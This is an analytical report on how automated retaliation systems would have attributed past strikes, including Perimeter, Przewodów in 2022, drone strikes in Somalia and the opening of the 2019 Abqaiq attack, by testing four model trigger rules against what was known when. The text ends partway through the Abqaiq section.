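# How automated retaliation would have fared in past disputes over who launched a strike

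## What automated retaliation is and how a strike is attributed

Automated retaliation is a counter-strike that a machine launches once set conditions are met, without a further human decision. Strategists have debated the idea since the early nuclear age, mostly imagining missiles launched after a capital had been destroyed. The idea now applies more widely. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) name automated self-defence as one of two ways existing artificial intelligence could enter a state's decision to go to war. Their examples are underwater or aerial vehicles that react to one another, and software that responds to a cyber attack by itself.

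The target of a counter-strike depends on who launched the original strike. After many of the missile and drone strikes of recent years, from Abqaiq in Saudi Arabia in 2019 to Kuwait in November 2026, officials revised the first account of who had fired, other governments disputed it, or the question was never settled. People usually had time to notice these problems, but a machine ordered to hit back within minutes would have acted on whatever data it had. Records of these strikes can be used to examine, case by case, whom it would have hit.

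### Interception, retaliation and who decides

Interception means destroying an incoming weapon, which requires knowing where the weapon is going but not who sent it. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, computes where a rocket will land and fires only if something worth protecting is there. Retaliation means striking the party that the victim holds responsible, so it requires attribution, a judgement about who carried out the strike.

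On 10 February 2018, according to a paper on The Forge, an Australian defence website, Israeli air defences shot down an armed Iranian drone that had flown in from Syria, and Israel soon struck the airbase it had taken off from. Shooting down the drone made sense whoever owned it, but the raid made sense only if Israel had correctly identified both the airbase and the operator. The raid also set off an exchange in which Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 and Israel bombed Syrian positions near Damascus.

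Navies automated interception decades ago. Many warships carry guns that can fire on an incoming missile by themselves, because a crew may have only seconds to react. The same time pressure rarely applies to retaliation, since the first weapon has already landed, though its advocates have other reasons for wanting it to be fast and certain.

Under pre-delegated retaliation, a subordinate commander may order the counter-strike on instructions the leadership gave in advance. Each British prime minister writes "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack has wiped out the government. In March 2026, Iran's forces worked from advance orders for conventional retaliation. In both arrangements a person still assesses the situation, though perhaps with very little information.

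A counter-battery radar tracks an incoming shell and computes the position of the gun that fired it. Normally a person receives that position and decides whether to fire back. If engineers connected the radar directly to a howitzer, with a rule to fire at any position a shell came from, this would be a simple example of automated retaliation. The person who wrote the rule would have decided how to respond to such cases in general, but nobody would review the particular case before the howitzer fired.

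A final human review before a strike sometimes changes the outcome. In June 2019, after Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran. He cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, over what The Forge's paper describes as worries about escalation and proportionality. Nobody doubted that Iran had fired, so no rule about attribution would have raised those concerns.

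Software that only recommends retaliation falls outside the definition. Erskine and Miller also distinguish such decision-support systems, where people make the final decision, from automated self-defence. The distinction is less clear in practice, because people tend to trust and follow a computer's output, as the same article describes, and an officer who approves every recommendation within seconds adds very little judgment. Automated retaliation does not require artificial intelligence, since a fixed if-then rule is enough.

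### The nearest real arrangements

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, so that an order to retaliate could still reach the missiles after a nuclear attack had killed the leadership or cut its communications. The Russian business-news outlet RBC gives the system's history in *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*. A secret government decree started the project in 1974. Perimeter's central component is a command rocket, which carries a powerful transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order as it flies. In a 1984 exercise, a command rocket took off near Polotsk, in Belarus, and sent the order to an intercontinental missile at Baikonur, whose warhead landed on a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on duty in January 1985.

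General Sergei Karakaev, commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, said in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter was still on combat duty, as quoted in Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei*. The newest documents concern a command centre inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, the subject of a joint investigation by the Sunday Times, Danwatch and the Dossier Center in September 2026. Procurement records show that large quantities of building material went to the site, officially called "object 1335", between 2018 and 2024, according to the government newspaper's summary, *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026). *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) rejects headlines announcing that Russia had reactivated the system. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, accepts that the site had a major upgrade,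 but points out that Russia never switched the system off and finds no sign that the upgrade changed the principles of command.

How much the machine does by itself is a matter of report. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* sets out the logic as a chain of conditions:

1. Someone has switched the system on.
2. Its sensors then look for signs that a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil.
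3. If they find such signs, the system checks whether any link to the General Staff's war room remains. If one does, and some time passes (probably between 15 minutes and an hour) without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that officials who could order a counter-attack are still alive.
4. If the link is dead, launch authority passes at once to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

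On this account a human takes the last step, so Perimeter is pre-delegated retaliation in which a machine does the delegating. People also start the process. Podvig writes that the leadership could issue a "preliminary command" once early warning had detected an attack. David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system, describes a "higher authority" flipping the switch, in a passage reproduced in Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. However, *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports a recent claim by one of Perimeter's developers that modernisation has made it possible to do without the final human decision once the system is active in the relevant mode. This is one person's statement about a classified system, but if it is true, Perimeter would count as automated retaliation.

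None of the reported conditions concerns who the attacker is. Soviet planners in 1985 seem to have taken that as given, which was reasonable when so few states could have destroyed Moscow. The same assumption is much less safe for a drone strike on a fuel tank, which many more actors could carry out.

North Korea has made the most explicit published commitment to automated retaliation. On 8 September 2022 its parliament passed a law on nuclear forces, and state media published the text. The law provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan settled in advance, if an attack by hostile forces endangers the command and control of the country's nuclear weapons. The strike would target those forces and the place where the provocation began. No public information establishes what machinery, if any, would carry this out. "Automatically" could mean that a computer would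 order the launch, but it could equally mean that missile crews have standing orders, in which case the law describes pre-delegated retaliation. The text also does not specify how anyone would identify where the provocation began while the command system was under attack.

The third arrangement is for cyber operations, and the only source for it is Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked files of the US National Security Agency. In an interview with James Bamford that Wired published in August 2014, he described a programme named MonsterMind. He said the software would scan traffic entering the United States for the patterns of a known or suspected attack, block the attack, and then fire back with no human involvement. The agency declined to comment. Snowden objected that such a system could blame the wrong country, because attackers route their traffic through computers in innocent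 countries. Someone in China could make an attack look Russian, he argued, and the United States might end up shooting back at a Russian hospital. A missile's origin is harder to disguise, but a drone's can be disguised almost as easily if it flies a roundabout route or was built by a third country.

### The three parts of an attribution

The question "who did it?" covers three separate judgements, and an official can get one right and the others wrong.

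The launch place is the territory, sea or airspace from which the weapon was launched. The responsible actor is the state or armed group that fired it or ordered the firing. Intent is whether that actor meant to hit what the weapon hit, rather than hitting it through a malfunction, a navigation error, an unauthorised launch or a shot at something else. In the Israeli episode of 2018, the launch place was Syria and the responsible actor was Iran, so a rule that treated the two as the same would have blamed Syria even with perfect radar. The Forge's paper regards telling a deliberate attack from a machine's malfunction as a central difficulty, and argues that people are more likely to read an error as an attack in a tense period.

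The first assessment of a strike is the earliest recorded statement by an official, named or unnamed, about who fired. It is of little use unless we know how many hours after the strike it was made. Being wrong after forty minutes is a different kind of failure from being wrong after four days, and only the early assessment relies on evidence similar to what an automated system would have had.

### The evidence, in the order it arrives

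Infrared satellites provide the first evidence of a ballistic missile launch by detecting the heat of the rocket plume. The motor burns for about a minute in a short-range missile and up to five minutes in an intercontinental one. The plume shows where the missile was launched, and its brightness and duration give some indication of the missile's class, but none of this identifies who gave the order.

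Radar then measures the missile's position and speed over a short arc of its flight. Because gravity and air resistance determine the missile's path after the motor stops, these measurements can be used to calculate both where it will land and where it was launched. Small measurement errors grow as the path is traced back to the launch point. An error of one degree in heading, carried back over 300 kilometres, shifts the computed launch point sideways by about 5 kilometres (300 × tan 1° ≈ 5.2). That hardly matters in the middle of a large country, but near a border it can place the launcher in the wrong state.

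The same track gives a rough weapon type within minutes, because ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and propeller drones differ in speed, height and manoeuvres. Identifying the exact model usually requires wreckage.

Claims and denials follow, often within hours. They are the only early evidence that bears directly on who was responsible, but they are easy to make. An armed group may claim a strike that its patron carried out, and a government may deny a strike it ordered or say nothing. Video from phones and security cameras tends to surface around the same time. It can capture the weapon's direction of approach, its outline and the sound of its engine, but someone has to check where and when the video was filmed, because old footage circulates after every strike.

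Debris is the last evidence to become available. Collecting it takes hours at best, and a published analysis may take months. Serial numbers and circuit boards can identify the model and sometimes the production batch. Leftover fuel limits how far the weapon can have flown. An intact navigation memory may hold the route, including the launch site, and investigators who recover one can sometimes correct a radar estimate long after people have decided who launched the strike.

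For a ballistic missile, at least, the data available in the first ten minutes are mostly about geography. The launch site is known early, but it takes longer to establish who was responsible. Their intent may never be known without an admission or access to the other side's records.

### Why low, slow weapons often leave no launch point

A satellite may not detect a drone or cruise missile at all. Many of these weapons take off using a small booster that burns for a few seconds, then fly on a piston or jet engine that gives off far less heat than a rocket.

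The curve of the earth limits how far away a radar can detect a target. The maximum distance in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the target in metres. A radar with its antenna at 30 metres can detect a missile at an altitude of 100 kilometres from about 1,300 kilometres away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 64 kilometres, or less if there are hills in the way. A propeller drone cruising at 180 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 21 minutes, at the end of a flight that may have lasted several hours. An airborne radar at 9,000 metres could detect the same drone from about 430 kilometres, but few states keep one aloft around the clock. Operators also often set radars to ignore small, slow objects so that birds and road traffic do not fill the screen.

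The part of a drone's flight that radar does detect is hard to trace back to a launch point. A ballistic missile's path leads back to a single origin, but a drone can steer, and its route may include several turns meant to mislead. Extending the last leg backward in a straight line points to a country, sometimes a plausible one, but the drone may never have been there. The launcher may also have been a truck, a boat or another aircraft that is gone long before anyone starts to look for it.

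When there is no plume and no usable track, investigators have to rely on identifying the weapon. In the Horn of Africa, fragments are often the only clue because few governments give details of their strikes, according to Digi24's *Atacurile fantomă și armatele invizibile ale războiului modern*, which relays reporting by the Guardian. The article counts at least 11 countries and militant groups that operate military drones in the region.

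### Baxaya: the maker and the user

On 21 May 2026 a strike hit a cave near Baxaya, in the Golis Mountains of Puntland, a semi-autonomous region in northern Somalia. It killed a pregnant woman and her three daughters, aged 12 to 14, and wounded the girls' father. The family had been herding goats in an area that Puntland's government had declared a safe zone. No government claimed responsibility for the strike.

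Early suspicion fell on countries whose aircraft were already operating in the area. Antiwar.com's report that month, *Suspected US or UAE Airstrike Kills Pregnant Woman and Three Children*, named as suspects the United States, which had stepped up its bombing of an Islamic State affiliate in those mountains, and the United Arab Emirates, which also flew there. It described Turkey as a less obvious candidate because reports placed Turkish strikes in the south, against the armed group al-Shabaab.

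The fragments then turned out to be Turkish. The finding comes from a Guardian investigation of 25 November 2026. Axadle's *Investigation Identifies Turkish-Made Missiles in Deadly Somalia Airstrike* credits the Guardian, while The Rio Times' *Probe Ties Turkish Missile to Somalia Strike* (2026) summarises the investigation without naming the newspaper. Armament Research Services, a consultancy that identifies weapons, examined photographs of debris from two missiles. It recognised a MAM, a small guided munition from the Turkish firm Roketsan, and judged that a Bayraktar TB2 drone, also Turkish, had most likely dropped it.

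That identifies the weapon type about as well as photographs can six months after the event. It doesn't establish who was responsible, because Turkey, the Emirates and Somalia's federal government all fly Bayraktar drones over the country. None of the three answered when the newspaper asked which of them had dropped the bomb. Debris can rule out a suspect more readily than it can prove one responsible. If the identification holds, it is evidence against US responsibility, because the United States does not fly the TB2.

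In a second strike in the same region, the indicators may all point to different countries. On 10 November 2026 a bomb killed two men near Togga Gaaca who, a relative said, were collecting frankincense. Analysts thought a tail fin most likely came from a Chinese-made guided bomb of a type the Emirates had reportedly bought, according to Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. US Africa Command denied carrying out a strike that day, and the Emirates did not respond. Puntland officials said Emirati drones had been striking the area for almost two years, and the Guardian traced such strikes to an airbase in Puntland that the Emirates share with the United States. If the Emirates did carry out this strike from that base, the weapon was Chinese, the launch site was in Somalia and the attacker was the Emirates.

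A claim of responsibility does not always establish who launched a strike, either. Amnesty International investigated two strikes that killed 23 civilians on a Somali farm on 18 March 2024 and identified the same Turkish combination of munition and drone. The day after the strikes, Somalia's information ministry announced that it had killed more than 30 al-Shabaab militants in two villages. The Rio Times reports that Amnesty still could not establish whether Turkish or Somali forces had operated the drones.

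Drone exports make this problem widespread. Feroz reports in *Töten zum Diskontpreis* that 28 states acquired large armed drones in the past five years, and that 21 of them bought Turkish models. In Sudan's civil war, the army flies Iranian drones and its opponents fly Chinese ones. A system that retaliated against the country that made the drones would fire missiles at Iran and China.

### Four model triggers

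To work out how an automated system would have responded in a past dispute, we need to specify what would have triggered it. The four rules below are model triggers. None is any state's known doctrine, and a real system would probably combine them.

- The report trigger retaliates against whoever the first official statement, leak or claim of responsibility names.
- The weapon-type trigger retaliates against the state whose design or known arsenal the weapon matches.
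- The launch-point trigger retaliates against the territory from which sensors place the launch.
- The agreement trigger retaliates only if the launch point and one independent indicator agree after a set waiting time.

"Independent" means the second indicator must not derive from the first. If an official names a country because the radar pointed there, the official's statement adds no new evidence.

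A hypothetical strike shows how much the four rules can differ. At 02:10 a drone sets fire to a fuel depot in Norland. An armed group launched it from a truck in Southland, whose government knew nothing of the plan. The group had secretly bought the drone from Eastland, which designed it. Norland has a long-running border dispute with Westland, which had no part in the strike. A Norland radar aircraft happened to be flying and tracked the drone almost from take-off. The example assumes that each rule receives its input at the moment given, that the machine can match wreckage to a design, and that the agreement trigger waits 24 hours and checks once.

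| Trigger | What sets it off | Time | Whom it strikes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch-point | The radar track, traced back to Southland | 02:15 | Southland | Right launch place, wrong actor |
| Report | An unnamed Norland official blames Westland | 02:50 | Westland | Wrong on every count |
| Weapon-type | An engine in the wreckage matches an Eastland design | 09:00 | Eastland | Right maker, wrong actor |
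| Agreement | Radar points to Southland, the engine to Eastland | 02:10 the next day | Nobody | No wrong strike, no answer to the attack |

Three of the rules each start a war with a different government, none of which attacked. The agreement trigger does not retaliate, which is the best result available in this case, although a supporter of automated retaliation would call it a failure to deter.

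Small changes to the scenario change the results. Suppose Southland's army also flies the Eastland drone. The wreckage then matches Southland's known arsenal and the radar also points to Southland. Because these two independent indicators agree, the agreement trigger strikes Southland after 24 hours, even though it is the wrong actor. An attacker who knew the rule could arrange this by launching a weapon that a neighbour is known to own from that neighbour's soil. Or suppose the radar aircraft was on the ground. The track then begins some 60 kilometres out, and the launch-point trigger either does not fire or extends the track backwards in a straight line into whichever country lies behind it.

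None of the four rules tests for intent, so each would have produced the same result if the drone had been aimed at a military target in Southland and had strayed over the border.

The Baxaya case shows that the weapon-type trigger is ambiguous. If a machine guarding Puntland had used this trigger and received the fragment analysis on the first day instead of six months later, matching by design would have identified Turkey, while matching by known arsenal would have identified Turkey, the Emirates and Somalia's federal government. The programmer would have had to decide beforehand what the machine should do with three names. The report trigger would not have fired in the first days, assuming that no official named a culprit and that the machine ignored press speculation.

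### What a replay of past strikes can support

Replaying a real strike through these rules is difficult because few early records exist. Officials seldom say within the first hour who fired, or nobody records the minute they said it. Most recorded first assessments date from several hours after the strike or from the next day, while the systems that people worry about would act within minutes. A replay therefore often gives the system more time, and so better information, than it would have had.

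The sensor data are mostly classified. Governments publish a radar track when it suits them, usually weeks later and with parts missing. The input for the launch-point trigger therefore generally has to come from what officials said the sensors showed.

Public statements are an imperfect substitute for the data a machine would have received, and they can mislead in either direction. A government with a clear track may stay vague to avoid being pushed into a response, in which case a machine with the raw data would have done better than the public record suggests. A government may also sound certain for political reasons when its data are thin, and the machine might then have held back. Only the report trigger avoids this problem, because the public statement is its actual input.

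The later finding used to judge whether a trigger would have been right can also be wrong, or can come from a party to the dispute. If investigators still disagree about who launched the strike, a replay can show only that the trigger would have acted on an unsettled attribution.

Replays also hold everyone's behaviour fixed, even though those involved in the real disputes knew that people would decide whether to retaliate. If a state had announced that a machine would answer any strike within ten minutes, some attackers might have decided not to strike, others might have taken more care to make the strike look like someone else's, and officials might have been more cautious about briefing journalists.

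## Przewodów, November 2022: a Ukrainian missile reported as Russian

At 15:40 on 15 November 2022, a missile exploded at a grain-drying site in Przewodów, a Polish village about six kilometres from Ukraine, and killed two men. Russia was firing about a hundred missiles at Ukraine that day, its heaviest barrage of the war up to then. Poland belongs to NATO, whose treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, so if Russia had fired this missile too, the alliance's thirty members would have had to decide whether they were at war.

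Russia almost certainly did not fire the missile that hit Przewodów. The best evidence suggests that Ukraine's air defences fired it at a Russian missile, and that it failed to self-destruct and flew on into Poland. But the first official to speak called it Russian, and more than six hours passed before a Western official publicly questioned that.

The table gives Polish time. Where no source records the hour, it gives the part of the day.

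| Polish time | Hours after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November, 15:40 | 0:00 | The missile explodes |
| 19:32 | 3:52 | A US intelligence official's tip reaches the Associated Press newsroom |
| 19:41 | 4:01 | The Associated Press alert goes out: Russian missiles have crossed into Poland |
| Evening | roughly 4 to 8 | Ukraine accuses Russia; the Pentagon and the White House decline to confirm |
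| Around midnight | about 8 | Poland's foreign ministry calls the missile "Russian-made" |
| 16 November, 02:00 | 10:20 | President Biden's emergency meeting with allied leaders begins in Bali |
| By 03:25 | by 11:45 | Biden tells reporters that a launch from Russia is "unlikely" |
| Soon after 06:00 | over 14 | The Associated Press warns newsrooms that three US officials contradict its story |
| Daytime | about 16 to 24 | Poland's president and NATO's secretary general say the missile was probably Ukrainian |
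| After 18:00 | over 26 | The Associated Press withdraws the story and publishes a correction |

### Nine minutes in a newsroom

The first assessment came from a senior US intelligence official whom the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, did not name. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* uses the newsroom's internal messages to describe how AP came to publish it. A reporter posted that the official had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Moldova and Poland. An editor asked whether AP could send an alert or needed a second source. The reporter replied that the decision was not his to make, and that he was at a doctor's appointment and had passed on all he knew. Another editor then published the story, wrongly believing that a senior manager had vetted the tip. The manager had approved the same source before but knew nothing of this story.

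AP (2022) followed the alert with a full story, in which a second unnamed person confirmed that "apparent Russian missiles" had struck about 15 miles from the border. The village is about four miles from the border. The second person may have been repeating the same early information and added the error about distance.

News outlets stated the claim with more certainty as it spread. Ukrainska Pravda's *US intel confirms Russian missiles entered Polish territory* (2022), published 22 minutes after AP's alert, presented one anonymous official's claim as a confirmation by American intelligence. Fox News cited a "senior U.S. official" for a Russian missile within minutes of AP, according to The Spokesman-Review's *How an anonymous source raised false alarm of Russian strike on Poland*. Anyone counting sources that evening would have found several, but could not have told how many were independent.

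The official AP cited blamed the wrong country, did not say where the missile was launched and said nothing about intent. AP staff told Semafor they did not think the tip was deliberate misinformation, and Semafor says it may have reflected what senior officials believed just after the explosion. If so, an automated system using the government's internal messages might have done no better than one using news reports.

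In a video address the same evening, President Volodymyr Zelensky called the explosion "a Russian missile strike on collective security" and urged action, according to Meduza's *'Likely an accident from Ukrainian air defenses'* (2022). He may have believed the missile was Russian, but Ukraine also stood to gain if NATO believed it. In a 2025 interview, Andrzej Duda, Poland's president at the time of the explosion, agreed that Zelensky had pressed him to call the missile Russian.

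In the U.S. Department of Defense's transcript *Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera Press Briefing* (2022), the Pentagon's press secretary repeatedly said he had no information to corroborate the reports of a Russian missile landing in Poland. A journalist asked whether, as a matter of policy, the Pentagon would treat such a landing as a miscalculation or as grounds for invoking NATO's mutual-defence clause. Ryder declined to speculate about "potential ifs and thens". Anyone programming an automated counter-strike would have to decide in advance how it should respond in such cases.

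The White House could not confirm the reports either. Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman was privately asking foreign diplomats to keep their reactions "measured", according to *How the Biden White House scrambled after Poland missile blast*, a Reuters account published in The Business Standard.

### What "Russian-made" left open

Around midnight Poland's foreign ministry announced that a "Russian-made missile" had landed in Przewodów. In the sentence just before that, the ministry described Russia's hours-long bombardment of Ukraine, and in the one just after it, the ministry said that the foreign minister had summoned the Russian ambassador to explain. The ministry never wrote that Russia had fired the missile, but a reader could easily conclude that it had. Duda was more careful, saying that the missile was "most probably" Russian-made and that officials did not know for sure who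 had fired it (Kim, Miller and Balsamo, 2022, *Biden says it is ‘unlikely’ missile that killed 2 in Poland*).

"Russian-made" was compatible with a Ukrainian launch because both armies used the S-300, a Soviet-designed system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Ukraine relied on its Soviet-era batteries to defend its cities. Russia also fired some of its S-300 missiles at targets on the ground, so knowing that this was an air-defence missile did not settle who had fired it. On 16 November, Poland's justice minister announced that searchers had found S-300 debris and that both Russian and Ukrainian forces used the type, according to Radio Lublin's *Zbigniew Ziobro* (2022).

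Several newsrooms failed to distinguish between a Russian-made missile and one fired by Russia. According to The Spokesman-Review, CNN reported in an update that Poland had confirmed a Russian-made missile, without mentioning that Ukraine used the same weapons. A CBS correspondent said on air that the missiles could have been either side's, but the network's tweet promoting his report began "RUSSIAN MISSILE STRIKE". A program that reads headlines would have received the tweet but not the correspondent's caveat.

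### The radar track and when it arrived

A NATO aircraft monitoring events in Ukraine from over Poland tracked the missile that day. Ukrainska Pravda's *NATO aircraft tracked missile that crossed into Poland* (2022) relays the CNN report that revealed this about twelve hours after the explosion. A NATO military official told CNN that the alliance and Poland had received the radar tracks, but did not say who had launched the missile or from where.

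The official also did not say when the tracks had arrived, which matters most for judging what information a machine could have had. The public record only sets limits on the timing. Soon after AP's alert, Ryder could not corroborate even an explosion in Poland. According to Reuters, Biden told the other leaders at the Bali meeting, which began ten hours and twenty minutes after the explosion, that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had caused it. He was less definite with reporters, saying that a launch from Russia was "unlikely in the lines of the trajectory" and that the information was preliminary.

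Trajectory data had therefore reached President Biden within about ten hours. Military staffs may have had it much sooner, since a missile of this kind flies for a few minutes at most and a radar aircraft can transmit its detections in real time. But no public source states that Biden's remark was based on this aircraft's track, and other American sensors might have detected the launch. Much of the delay probably came from checking the data and passing the result up to the leaders.

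Biden's public remark also concerned only where the missile was launched. Russian forces could still have fired it from outside Russia. Ryder had said at the same Pentagon briefing that Russia was launching that day's strikes partly from aircraft and partly from the ground. Ruling out Russian forces as well required knowing the missile's type and range.

### The call to Moscow

General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, tried that evening to reach his Russian counterpart, General Valery Gerasimov. "Some attempts were made. No success," he told reporters, according to the Reuters reconstruction. He reached the top generals of Ukraine, Poland and other NATO countries, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had his own channel to Russian officials but made no contact with them about the explosion.

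Gerasimov may not have been able to help. Russia's defence ministry had already publicly denied striking anything near the Polish border. That denial was a better guide to who had fired than anything Washington or Kyiv had put out, although governments had good reason to distrust it. The same statement claimed that photographs from the scene had "nothing to do" with Russian weapons, and the next day the ministry identified the wreckage as an S-300.

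Milley's failed call did little harm because nobody was about to shoot. If a machine had already fired at Russia because of the AP alert, he would have needed that call to explain that the strike was an error and that no more would follow. He could not get through that evening even though NATO and Russia had not fired at each other.

### The physical evidence and the stalled prosecution

A Polish and American team used the missile's remains and the depth of the crater to calculate the direction it had come from and how much fuel it had burned, according to Jakub Kumoch, then the Polish president's foreign-policy chief, in The Kyiv Independent's *There is evidence that Ukrainian air defense missile fell in Przewodow*. Kumoch also mentioned video but would not describe it because the recordings were classified. Direction and fuel use together indicate a launch area without relying on radar,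 which makes them a valuable check on the aircraft's track.

An early estimate of the missile's range would have led that check to keep Belarus on the list of possible launch sites. On 16 November, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki said the range was possibly more than 150 kilometres (Radio Lublin, *Premier*, 2022). In September 2023, the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that Polish experts had identified the weapon as a 5V55, an older S-300 missile with a range of 75 to 90 kilometres (Fornusek, *Polish investigation concludes Ukrainian air defense missile fell on Polish soil*, 2023). The experts estimated that a Russian battery in Belarus could have been no closer than 150 kilometres to Przewodów, so its missile could not have reached the village.

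According to the newspaper, Ukraine launched two missiles at a Russian one that was heading for a power plant near Lviv. One hit the Russian missile and the other kept flying. The second missile's self-destruct mechanism should have worked at a certain height, and investigators did not know why it had failed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) reports that prosecutors allegedly knew the exact launch site. All of this came from unnamed sources. The prosecutors' spokesman confirmed that the expert report existed but kept its contents secret.

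No court has tested these findings. In a letter to parliament dated 2 October 2024, Myrcha (2024), a deputy justice minister, reported that prosecutors had told him they had questioned dozens of witnesses, collected material from the air operations centre in Warsaw, and obtained a military institute's opinion on the missile's type, trajectory and launch site. They were still waiting for the United States and Ukraine to answer requests for legal assistance, and Myrcha named no suspect. The Polish radio station RMF FM reported, apparently also in 2024, that prosecutors had suspended the case because Ukraine would not cooperate. According to Online.ua's *Poland suspends the investigation of missile crash in Przewodów*, they still lacked information that would establish with complete certainty who had fired the missile and from where.

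Ukraine never accepted the finding. Zelensky said on 16 November that he had "no doubt that it was not our missile", citing reports from his own military. Biden replied the next day, "That's not the evidence", according to RFE/RL's *Biden Disputes Ukrainian Leader's Comments*. Another Ukrainian official promised proof of a "Russian trace", and Ukraine asked to join the investigation. But an unnamed US official told CNN that Ukraine's military had already informed the United States and other allies that it had tried to intercept a Russian missile near the site at about the time of the explosion. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine tells US, allies it attempted missile interception* (2022) relayed the report. Ukraine's account came close to admitting that the missile was its own, and unlike the statements from Warsaw and Brussels, it did not depend on NATO's radar.

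There is therefore strong evidence of where the missile was launched and who was responsible, although the full evidence is secret and one government disputes it. There was little dispute about intent. "No one accuses Ukraine of deliberately hitting Polish territory," Kumoch said.

### The four triggers on the night

Suppose an automated system armed with conventional missiles had been guarding Poland that evening, had received the information in the clock above, and could fire without a human check.

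The report trigger would retaliate against Russia at 19:41, assuming it accepts unnamed officials quoted by a news agency and interprets "Russian missiles" as missiles fired by Russia. The phrase can also mean missiles built in Russia, and AP's correction concerned that difference. A stricter rule that waits for a named official of any country would act on Zelensky's statement and still strike Russia. A rule that accepts only Polish officials would receive the foreign ministry's statement around midnight, and whether it fired would depend on how it interpreted "Russian-made". Only a rule that waited for a Polish or NATO leader to say who had fired would have avoided Russia, and it would have identified Ukraine as the launcher instead.

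If the weapon-type trigger goes by where a missile was designed, it also identifies Russia, perhaps as early as the midnight statement and certainly once the debris had been matched to the S-300. If it goes by which countries are known to have the missile, it identifies at least two, Russia and Ukraine. The programmer could set it to select the more hostile of the two, which would usually be a sensible guess in this war. In this case, it would have started a war between NATO and Russia over a missile that Russia did not fire.

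A launch-point trigger connected to the aircraft's radar would probably not have retaliated against Russia. Over the missile's maximum range of 90 kilometres, a one-degree error in heading shifts the computed launch point by only about 1.6 kilometres, which leaves it in western Ukraine. This assumes that the radar began tracking the missile soon after launch, because a guided missile can turn, and its later heading may not point back to the launch site. With such a track, the system could have computed the launch point within minutes, long before AP received its tip.

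The sensors were much more accurate than the early headlines about where the missile came from. AP's story stayed up, with amendments, for about a day. But an automated system using the sensor data would have retaliated against Ukraine. If it had aimed at the launch point, it would have hit an air-defence battery that had just been protecting a power plant from Russian missiles. Poland would have attacked a country it was helping to arm, during the largest bombardment that country had yet suffered.

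The agreement trigger, with the 24-hour wait used earlier, checks its evidence at 15:40 on 16 November. This example assumes that the radar track is available by then and that the debris has been identified as coming from an S-300. If the trigger attributes the weapon to the country that designed it, the track points to Ukraine and the debris to Russia, so it holds fire. If it goes by which countries are known to have the weapon, the two agree on Ukraine and it strikes. Ukraine's own account of an attempted interception, a better independent indicator than either, became public about an hour after the check, so a longer wait would have strengthened the evidence that the missile was Ukrainian and made a strike on Ukraine more likely.

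So the most careful of the four rules can correctly identify both the launch place and the actor and still produce an indefensible strike, because it has no category for an accident. One could add an exception, such as barring the machine from retaliating for a missile launched from an area under air attack. That would have worked here, and the data were available at once because radar operators could see the Russian barrage. But any hostile government that knew of the exception could then hit Poland without triggering retaliation, by firing from an area during another country's air raid on it.

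NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that Ukraine had probably fired the missile, but that this was "not Ukraine's fault" and Russia bore "ultimate responsibility" because it had started the war. Whether or not one accepts his moral argument, he distinguished the party that fired the missile from the party to blame, which none of the four trigger rules can do. Nobody retaliated against either country.

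Even when investigators know whose missile it is, they may not know whether the strike was deliberate. In November 2026 three cruise missiles came down in uninhabited parts of eastern Poland. Prosecutors quickly identified them as Russian Kh-101s but still had to find out whether someone had aimed them at Poland or whether a fault, lack of fuel, jamming or air defences had brought them down there, according to Radio Eska's *Trzy rosyjskie rakiety spadły w Polsce. Prokuratura bada sprawę*. A trigger based on weapon type would have identified the right country within hours, but it would have fired before anyone had established whether the strike was intended.

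## Abqaiq and Khurais, September 2019: a claim the UN panel rejected and a disputed launch site

Within hours of the September 2019 attack on Saudi Arabia's oil industry, an armed group claimed responsibility, but no government has published a track of the weapons from launch to target. By contrast, radar tracked the missile that hit Przewodów three years later, and nobody claimed to have fired it.

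At 03:31 on 14 September 2019, cruise missiles began hitting the Khurais oil field in eastern Saudi Arabia. Ten minutes later, drones began hitting Abqaiq, the largest crude-oil processing plant in the world, and by 03:50 the attack was over. Saudi output fell overnight from 9.8 million barrels a day to about 4.1 million, a loss of roughly 5 percent of world production. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, 2020) gives these times and figures. The panel's five specialists monitored UN sanctions on Yemen for the Security Council.

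### The first five days

The Houthis, an armed movement that holds Yemen's capital and much of its north, had been fighting a Saudi-led coalition since 2015 with Iranian support. Shortly after the strikes, their military spokesman, Yahya Saree, said on television that the movement had carried out the attack with ten drones and help from sympathisers inside Saudi Arabia.

US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo contradicted him the same day, tweeting that Iran had "launched an unprecedented attack on the world's energy supply" and that there was "no evidence the attacks came from Yemen". This was the first assessment by a named government official. The Panel places it "just hours after" the strikes, and the tweet's Saturday date in Washington means it came no later than about 27 hours after the first impact. Finnegan and Raddatz (2019), in *Pompeo blames Iran for major attack on Saudi oil facility*,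 quote an unnamed senior official as saying "It was Iran." The White House blamed nobody in its statement that day, and the Saudi-led coalition said it was still investigating.

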